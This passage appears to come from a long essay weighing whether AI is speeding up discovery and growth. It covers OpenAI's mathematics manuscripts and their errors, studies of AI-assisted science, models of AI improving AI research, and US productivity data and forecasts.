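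Some of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results among 719 remaining manuscripts, or about 42 per cent. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts Lean projects for only 173 manuscripts, so the share depends on what one counts.

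OpenAI withdrew the other three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that none of the three had a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others.

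Later checks have found many more mistakes but few that invalidate a result. *OSVerify*, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, some of which may come from other releases. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions survived revision. The same work gives a reason not to rely on AI reviewers alone. Three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong with a separate AI-assisted proof before OSVerify caught an error that invalidated it.

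A Lean check is much stronger evidence, but it covers only the statement written in Lean. One OpenAI manuscript claims that a two-dimensional shape with certain properties exists. Shen and colleagues show that its Lean version proves only that such a shape exists in some number of dimensions, not necessarily two. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes, but an AI reviewer with access to the whole project overlooked it.

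Such mismatches are common even when people write the Lean statements carefully. People wrote and reviewed 50 statements for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), and AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on detecting mismatches, and the best was right 83 per cent of the time. A mismatch doesn't necessarily make a result false. The mathematician Anders Hansen and his team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's earlier proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, differs from the accompanying paper, but Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

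### When does a proof count as faster discovery?

A correct proof may still not be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found published solutions that the person maintaining the list of problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) used AI to survey 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were famous. The survey classed some methods as new and many as new combinations of known ones, and found that several manuscripts did not cite close precursors. It identified no new theory on the scale of the greatest in modern mathematics. These judgements are provisional because Xie did not verify the proofs or run the Lean code.

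The best evidence of discovery would be other people using the results. Xie reports using a lemma from one manuscript about the limits of simple computing circuits to prove a more general theorem, whose proof is to appear separately. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, the number theorist Dongryul Kim says that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture has removed technical difficulties from his work. But nobody had finished checking the proof, and Kim doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

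Poor writing makes such reuse harder. One mathematician quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) called some of the manuscripts AI rubbish, though another thought those he had seen were better at citing other authors. Aryal's *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measured how much repetition Lean proofs avoid by proving a step once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving, compared with 73 per cent for Lean's main library, which is a demanding standard because its contributors write it for reuse.

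Critics and admirers disagree about how much a solved problem is worth before people understand the solution. *Slopocalypse*, a blog post hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, calls solved problems a proxy for new understanding and accuses OpenAI of pursuing the proxy. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. On this view, progress is now limited by how fast people can understand theorems rather than how fast they can be proved. More capable AI might ease that limit by explaining its proofs better, or avoid it by applying the ideas itself.

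A fair test would fix a list of open problems in advance and compare the number solved each year before and after AI. The commentator thezvi cites a count in which the release solves 90 of the 500 leading open problems. If people had been solving five of them a year, that would be 18 years of work. But a single release could reflect a backlog of problems that suited the new method, so the pace would have to continue, and so far it has. OpenAI announced three more major results on 26 October, though it had not released the proof of one of them. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and 72news.ru says researchers have since verified the proof.

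Mathematics has very probably sped up, as measured by the number of problems solved. Whether mathematicians' understanding is also growing faster is much less clear. We can infer little about biology from this, because researchers testing a new idea there still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond.

### Scientists who use AI

Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), used a language model to identify AI-assisted research among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics that was about 5 per cent narrower, and scientists building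 on the same work engaged with one another 22 per cent less. The researchers suggest that AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data.

Ambitious scientists in well-funded groups may be more likely to adopt AI, and they would have published more anyway, so the threefold gap does not mean that AI triples a scientist's output. Most of the period studied also came before modern chatbots.

Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), instead followed individual authors over time. They searched 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) for signs that a language model had helped to write the abstract. After authors began using a model, their output rose, compared with that of similar authors who had not, by 36 per cent on a server for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent on one for biology and 60 per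 cent on one for social science. This comparison may still exaggerate AI's effect, because authors might adopt it just as they enter a busy period.

Their results on quality cast more doubt on paper counts as a measure of discovery. Complex writing used to be a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI it was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal. Their evidence on the range of ideas differs from that of Hao and colleagues, since authors who used language models cited newer and more varied work. Both findings may be right, because individual authors can read more widely while the field as a whole concentrates on fewer topics.

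Neither study measures discoveries. A paper that claimed to do so, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, attracted great attention in late 2024. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists in random order. They reportedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes. The study seemed to be the evidence economists wanted, because it had a randomised design and tracked results from new material to product.

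In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Prominent economists had praised the paper, and journalists had reported its figures for six months. The company was anonymous and its data were private, so readers could not check whether the experiment had taken place. Future claims of this kind need an outside auditor with access to the company's records, or at least a second company to repeat the experiment.

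## How much would automated research speed up discovery and growth?

There is little reliable evidence on how much AI speeds up discovery outside mathematics, so economists estimate the effect with a model of how research produces knowledge. In the standard model, from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, more research brings more discoveries, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find.

### The growth of knowledge

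The model's central equation is:

growth rate of knowledge = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

Ord (2026) defines the terms in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A is the stock of knowledge so far, R is research input, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is above zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a point in favour of models of this kind is that they fit both the distant past, when food supply limited the population, and the steady growth of recent times.

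Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and β at about 2.9, using the study of research productivity by Bloom and his co-authors. With β rounded to 3, knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year only while research input grows by 3 per cent a year. The table shows what happens if AI raises research input tenfold overnight and input then goes back to growing by 3 per cent a year.

| Years after the jump | Growth of knowledge per year | Stock of knowledge, compared with no jump |
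|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.08 times |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 times |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 times |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.72 times |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 times |
| Eventually | 1.0% | 2.15 times |

Growth jumps tenfold because ten times as many researchers start from the same stock of knowledge. They then use up the easier ideas faster, so growth falls by more than half within five years. In the long run, the stock of knowledge is about twice as large as it would have been without the extra researchers (10^(1/3) = 2.15).

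To hold growth at 10 per cent after the jump, research input would have to keep rising by about 33 per cent a year (1.1^3 = 1.33), or roughly 17-fold every decade, which people can't sustain for long. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds, as is usual for this type of model, that long-run growth depends on population growth, while the intensity of research mainly affects the level of output.

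Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that a century of progress will fit into a decade. According to the equation, fitting a century of growth at 1 per cent into ten years would require research input of about 64 times today's level throughout the decade. If there is more duplication, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, which fits the same history, the figure rises to about 540 times.

### When AI improves AI

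AI researchers could supply growing research input because their own discoveries can increase their number. If better software halves the computing power that each of them needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. In Ord's simplest case, AI does all the research and A stands for the efficiency of AI software. Research input is then computing power (C) times A, and the equation becomes:

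growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises, even without more chips. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. For example, if λ is 1, β is 0.8 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the sixth takes 6 months. If β is 1.25 instead, each doubling takes 19 per cent longer than the last, and the sixth takes more than 28 months.

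For research in general β is about 3, so this loop can sustain itself only if AI software is much easier to improve than most things. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that it is, because AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. But the paper measures that effort by the number of human researchers. The computing power available for their experiments also grew enormously over the same years, and if it caused much of the improvement, the loop is weaker than the comparison suggests.

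*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. Discoveries in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

This can happen even if no field could sustain the acceleration alone. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in software knowledge raises each year's new discoveries by 0.8 per cent in software and 0.3 per cent in chip design, and that chip knowledge has the same effects in reverse. Software alone would slow down, because its discoveries grow by less than its stock of knowledge. But if both stocks rise by 1 per cent, each year's discoveries in both fields rise by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates. (Mathematicians would say that the largest eigenvalue of the matrix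 of these effects is above one.)

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity, a date at which the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects infinite output. The model could still accurately describe the early growth, before some limit slows it.

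Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each feedback loop could keep accelerating by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. The two chip loops also need laboratories and factories, so they would probably run more slowly.

### What could stop the loop

AI systems that do research need computing power to run experiments as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. If a company had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested. Nobody knows how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and one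 attempt to estimate it was inconclusive.

Software improvements may also depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which:

capability = T × the smaller of A and T

Here T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. Political opposition could also limit the supply of chips. Local protests helped stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

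Ord stresses the time each turn of the loop takes. If designing, training and testing a new system always takes six months, ten years allow only twenty turns. The gain could still be enormous, but a true singularity would require the time per turn to shrink rapidly towards zero. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes a related limit, which is that extra researchers can't run two experiments at once when one depends on the result of the other.

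Research in chemistry and biology also requires physical work, such as mixing reagents and feeding mice. If experiments were half of the work and the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments were 0.5, unlimited thinking would only double research input. By the equation, that doubling would eventually add about 26 per cent to knowledge. Research input could rise tenfold only if experiments made up no more than a tenth of the work.

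Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. AI might do that in software research, since most of the work happens on computers, but in a biology laboratory it would need capable robots.

### Two models with an author in common

In the Anthropic scenario model, research adds well under 1 per cent to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Davidson and colleagues' simulation reaches infinity within six years. Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the difference comes from what each model includes rather than from a disagreement between schools of economists.

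In the scenario model, research receives a share of GDP, about 3.5 per cent in 2024. AI raises research input only by making GDP larger, so in the extreme scenario input is about a third higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. With β at 2.9, that would eventually make the stock of ideas 10 per cent larger, but ideas accumulate slowly, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 per cent larger.

Korinek and colleagues also set AI's progress in advance, so discoveries in their model don't improve AI. In Davidson and colleagues' model, AI does all the software research, and its discoveries feed back into further research.

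The scenario model leaves out the loop, so its small figure is not evidence against the loop. The figure is a reasonable estimate of what ordinary research with a somewhat larger budget can add in less than four years. The six-year result rests on the demanding assumption that companies have already fully automated software research, so a forecaster who uses it still has to estimate when that will happen.

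### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. In their data, the efficiency of AI software and research input have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that doubling research input eventually doubles efficiency. A threefold gain in efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

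Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that it made them about four times as productive. That is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made them nine times as productive.

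Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only part of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by about 60 per cent (4^(1/3) = 1.59), or 3 per cent per point.

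The 15 per cent threshold is uncertain too. By another estimate, software efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that is right and research input only triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input has been growing much faster than threefold, the threshold is higher. The 9 per cent is also an average over a year or more, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

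AI companies publish other figures, which are hard to convert into research effort:

| Company's measure | Reported change | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Longer code isn't necessarily better code |
| Anthropic: research decisions in which Claude did better than people | From 50% for models of 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | The company chose and judged the decisions |
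| OpenAI: share of research computing devoted to AI coding | Up 100-fold in six months | It measures what AI uses, not what it discovers |

Test results are mixed as well. Recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced and their spending on researchers, experiments and AI labour. These figures would be much better evidence of how much AI speeds up research than more counts of lines of code.

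In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) splits AI's progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while gains in capability alone spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

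Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of total past research effort produces 1.07 doublings of AI's research labour, just above the 1 required for the loop to sustain itself. The corresponding estimate for capability is 3.45. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates extend below 1, and the loop sustains itself in 49 per cent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency improvement accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the loop sustains itself, more than all the other inputs combined. The loop never sustains itself in the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, but it does in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

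This looks more favourable to the loop than Cunningham and colleagues' result, but they ask whether the loop sustains itself today, while Tadepalli asks whether it eventually would if recent trends continued and AI took over more tasks. He leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49 per cent is probably too high. The evidence so far is consistent with AI speeding up its own development, but not with a loop that already sustains itself.

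### From a discovery to output

Better AI could produce medical discoveries quickly, but most of the work of developing a product comes after the discovery. Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for weight loss, is one of the most successful drugs of recent decades. Scientists identified GLP-1, the hormone it imitates, in the 1980s. The first drug to imitate the hormone reached American patients in 2005. American regulators approved Ozempic in 2017 and Wegovy in 2021.

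Trials took up a good part of that time. One of the main weight-loss trials treated patients for 68 weeks. Another trial followed more than 17,000 people for over three years on average to see whether the drug prevented heart attacks and strokes. After approval, Novo Nordisk couldn't fill injection pens fast enough, and the American shortage lasted until 2025. Many patients also had to wait until an insurer would pay.

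Even if AI had designed the molecule in an afternoon, patients would still have needed 68 weeks of treatment before the trial could measure the results. Testing ten times as many promising molecules would require roughly ten times as many trial patients. AI might help more by choosing better molecules. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so raising the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent would double the number of new drugs without any more trials.

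Even a very successful drug adds little to GDP. If a drug let 5 per cent of workers do 2 per cent more work, output would rise by at most 0.1 per cent. If it mainly helped retired people live longer, GDP per person would fall slightly, although most people would think the drug well worth having.

### When would faster science raise growth?

Discoveries about software can reach customers within days, because a company only has to update the systems in its data centres. But only a limited part of the economy can use discoveries this quickly. If that part accounts for 10 per cent of spending and its productivity growth rises from 1 to 10 per cent a year, national TFP growth rises by 0.9 percentage points. Tripling national TFP growth from 1 to 3 per cent, the lowest threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose, would require the same acceleration in about 22 per cent of the economy. The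 effect would also shrink over time if people spent a falling share of their income on the products that became cheaper.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might advance very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, while progress elsewhere stays slow. Software research could then speed up tenfold with little effect on GDP.

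Growth would respond much sooner if AI discovered something that most industries could use without long trials. The most obvious candidate is software that lets existing types of robot do ordinary physical work. Factories would still have to build the robots, but each robot could start work as soon as it arrived, and some could run experiments.

Even a temporary acceleration could matter if it were broad. In the example of a tenfold jump in research input, knowledge is still growing by 3 per cent a year after a decade. If the jump affected every field and firms used each discovery immediately, TFP growth would meet the lowest threshold for about ten years. In practice, delays would spread the same gain over a longer period and lower the peak growth rate.

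## Do economic data show a change yet, and which signs would come first?

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2 per cent in the second. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and business investment in AI and software. But growth was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, so one strong quarter is little evidence of a new trend. Building data centres also adds to GDP, so economists need other signs to tell whether AI is making people more productive.

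### The order of the signs

Suppose an insurance company starts using AI to settle claims. A cloud company must first build a data centre, so investment rises. The insurer then pays for the service, which adds to AI companies' revenue, and gradually uses it for more claims. Once the insurer reorganises its claims department, each remaining employee settles more claims a day. National productivity rises noticeably only after firms in many industries do the same. If machines do work that used to earn wages, a larger share of national income goes to the owners of capital. Finally, GDP grows faster if the employees the insurer no longer needs find other work.

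This order isn't strict, since GDP can also grow faster early, during construction. But it helps in judging the later signs. If national productivity jumped while hardly anybody used AI at work, the cause would probably be something other than AI.

### Investment and revenue

Investment has clearly risen. According to Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. In a $30 trillion economy, that would be a rise from about 1.3 to 2.5 per cent of GDP, although some of the money goes abroad or has little to do with AI.

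In the third quarter of 2026, US business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent, the fastest since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). These figures come from the first estimate by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which put GDP growth at 3.4 per cent. If business investment makes up about 14 per cent of GDP, it contributed about 1.8 points of that growth (0.14 × 12.7), but its net contribution was smaller because much of the investment went on imported equipment. Home building fell at a rate of 3.3 per cent, which Rainey attributes to competition from data centres.

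Revenue is a better sign than investment because it comes from customers who think AI is worth paying for. Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of $250 billion for the American AI sector in 2025 equals about 0.8 per cent of GDP, but it covers much more than the revenue of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If the five companies spend $760 billion in 2026, the equipment lasts six years and investors want a 10 per cent return, customers must pay roughly $175 billion a year to cover that investment, plus the cost of electricity and staff. Another year of equal spending would add another $175 billion a year.

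### Use at work

Surveys of workers give conflicting results on whether AI use is still spreading. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* lists one recent survey in which the share of people using generative AI for work fell, and two in which it kept rising towards 50 per cent. The Census Bureau's survey of firms found that 18 per cent used AI in late 2025, but its results are hard to compare over time because the bureau changed its question.

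Counting users or firms will probably become less informative. Only a net 4 per cent of firms expect to start using AI within three years, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, so a large effect would have to come mostly from firms that already use AI and give it more of their work. The share of work hours that involve generative AI measures this better. It rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025, and only about 13 per cent of working-age adults used the technology every day, according to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

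### Software, the closest case

If AI has raised output per worker anywhere, it should be in software. Programmers adopted AI early, computers can check much of the code it writes, and finished programs need no manufacturing or shipping. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

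Part of the gain seems to disappear between writing code and releasing it. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose that writing code used to take 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. Releases then rise by 30 per cent:

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.30

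Ordinary bottlenecks are enough to explain a gap of this size, but the real figures may have other causes, such as programmers writing code they later throw away.

The rest of the gain is lost between release and use. People have limited time for new apps, and an extra release may be a small update or a copy of an existing app. But download counts leave out software that firms write for themselves. A retailer that used AI to build a better inventory system, for example, would benefit without any downloads.

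National figures for the wider information and communications industry look more favourable, with output rising and employment falling in the third quarter of 2025. An economist at Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. That may be premature, because the industry also rents out data centres, which need few staff. Its output per worker can rise because it owns more machines, even if its programmers work no faster.

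Employment data give a little more evidence of a change. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) finds only modest differences overall between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared. But among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the sample, employment trends have been clearly worse in the most exposed occupations. The link appears where AI is used to automate tasks, but not where it is used to assist workers. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing beginners, but a correlation can't rule out other causes, such as firms having hired too many graduates during the pandemic.

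### National productivity

American output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but the growth rate has not risen as AI has improved. The table covers businesses outside farming.

| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% a year |
| Since the end of 2019 | 2.2% a year |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The first two figures come from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the next two from Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, and the last from *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The Tribune's 3.6 per cent is the annual rate for a single quarter. BLS calculated it before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth, so BLS will probably revise it upward, but that would add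 only a few tenths of a point to the full-year figure.

The faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Its best recent year was 2024, when AI was much weaker than it is now. AI may well have contributed since then, but the timing doesn't suggest it has been the main cause.

*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives another reason for doubt. It suggests that today's growth looks more like what followed the financial crisis than the boom of 1995 to 2000. In the boom, output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its usual 3 per cent, and productivity rose with it. After the crisis, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output. The past year only partly fits the post-crisis pattern, because hours rose by 0.2 per cent. But output grew by just 2.3 per cent, far below the pace of the late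 1990s.

### Capital's share and Nordhaus's tests

Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A rising share for capital is one of six tests for an approaching "economic singularity", which *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines as growth of more than 20 per cent a year.

In his model, a singularity requires an elasticity of substitution above one between labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Capital's share of income then rises towards 100 per cent. If the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers stays fixed and capital improves by 10 per cent a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, although workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

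The table gives his results and the latest version of the tests, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (July 2026).

| Nordhaus's test | His result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share of income | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
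| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could move either way |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Fast growth that the statistics miss | Negative | Dropped: hard to measure |

Nordhaus found the dates by extending past trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent. Since 2000 that share had risen by 0.47 points a year, which would bring it to 80 per cent around 2100. In the final paper, published in 2021, he still concluded that the singularity was not near. Today's figure gives almost the same date. If capital receives the 47 per cent of income that labour doesn't, its share would take another 70 years to reach 80 per cent at the same pace. To get there by 2040, it would have to rise by about 2.4 points a year.

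The Stanford researchers dropped the capital-to-output ratio as a test because they expect it to fall eventually, as each unit of capital produces more. They also added measures such as energy use and real interest rates, for a total of twelve.

For each measure, simulations based on data up to 2019 show what might have happened afterwards without a major change. A reading higher than 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence of change, and one higher than 95 per cent as strong evidence. In July, two measures showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present", and that seems right. If nothing had changed, chance alone would put two or three of the twelve measures at mild or above, fewer than the six observed, but several of the measures overlap, such as those of software's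 share of different kinds of capital. The simulations are also centred on each measure's 2010 level, so a share that has climbed steadily since then can count as strong evidence even if AI had no effect on it. Both strong readings continue upward trends that began long before ChatGPT.

### Forecasts for 2027

Wall Street's economists don't expect AI to raise growth in 2027. Their year-end forecasts, collected in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, put US GDP growth at 1.9 to 2.5 per cent, down from an expected 2.6 per cent in 2026. They think AI investment will keep rising, but more slowly. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028.

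The forecasters treat AI mainly as a source of spending. Bank of America's economists say continued double-digit investment growth could push up wages and inflation, while a collapse could cause a recession. Either could happen before anyone knows how much AI will eventually raise productivity.

### Why the figures fit both a small effect and a large one

Suppose AI added 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth in 2026. If its contribution stays at that level, AI will be a minor influence for decades. If it doubles every year, it will reach 0.4 points in 2028, 1.6 in 2030 and 6.4 in 2032. In 2028 the two paths would be only 0.3 points apart. Annual productivity growth fell by 0.9 points between 2024 and 2025, so nobody could tell from the national figures which path the economy was on. Firms reorganising to use AI would make it even harder to tell, because their measured productivity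 can fall before it rises.

Heavy investment doesn't settle whether a change has begun either, because it reflects what companies expect to earn, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter infer those expectations from the companies' spending, and find that planned investment up to 2027 fits a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity. They then assume a 50 per cent chance of another 2.7-fold rise in each of two years. If the two chances are independent, there is a 25 per cent probability that productivity ends up 2.7 times as high as it started, a 50 per cent probability that it ends up about 7 times as high, and a 25 per cent probability that it ends up about 20 times as high.

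### Readings to watch until the end of 2028

The early signs should separate the two cases before GDP does. Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030 provide a benchmark for the pace of AI use. If AI's share of work grew at a steady rate in each scenario, by the end of 2028 it would be about twice its mid-2026 level in the modest scenario, 5 times in the substantial one and 9 times in the extreme one. If the share of work hours that involve AI kept growing at its pace from late 2024 to mid-2025, it would grow three- or fourfold over two and a half years, between the modest and substantial scenarios.

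The other cut-offs in the table are rough judgements.

| Sign | Small effect | Early part of a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work, compared with mid-2026 | About double | Five to nine times |
| AI revenue | Too low to pay for the data centres | Pays for them and for further growth |
| Software | More releases, but few more users | Use and sales rise with releases |
| National output per hour | About 2% a year | Above 3% in both 2027 and 2028, without a fall in hours |
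| Capital's share of income | Up by half a point a year or less | Up by more than a point a year |

No single row would be enough to show that AI is changing the economy. Productivity grew by more than 3 per cent in 2024, and capital's share can rise because large companies charge higher prices. All five changes together would be much harder to explain without AI, especially if productivity rose most in the industries that used AI most.

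A fall in AI investment would be harder to interpret. It could mean that customers don't find AI worth the price, but higher interest rates or a fall in share prices could also cause it while use was still growing fast. Revenue and hours of use would then be better guides than spending on data centres, because companies can keep selling AI services from the data centres they already have.

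## When do forecasters and financial markets expect the threshold to be crossed?

American statistics can't yet distinguish a small effect of AI from the start of a large one, so any date for the threshold has to rely on expectations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger and fourteen co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey took eight hours on average. The median respondent in every group expects the American economy to grow by 3 per cent a year or less in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Even when asked to assume that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, no group gave a median forecast near 10 per cent.

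### Three scenarios for AI

Karger and his co-authors described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and does half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it does almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a person can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it does the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

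Respondents estimated the probability of each scenario. They also forecast growth over two five-year periods, first overall and then for each scenario. The table shows median growth forecasts and average probabilities. The probability that AI specialists gave to slow progress comes from Wladawsky-Berger.

| | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
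| Chance of moderate or rapid progress | 61% | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
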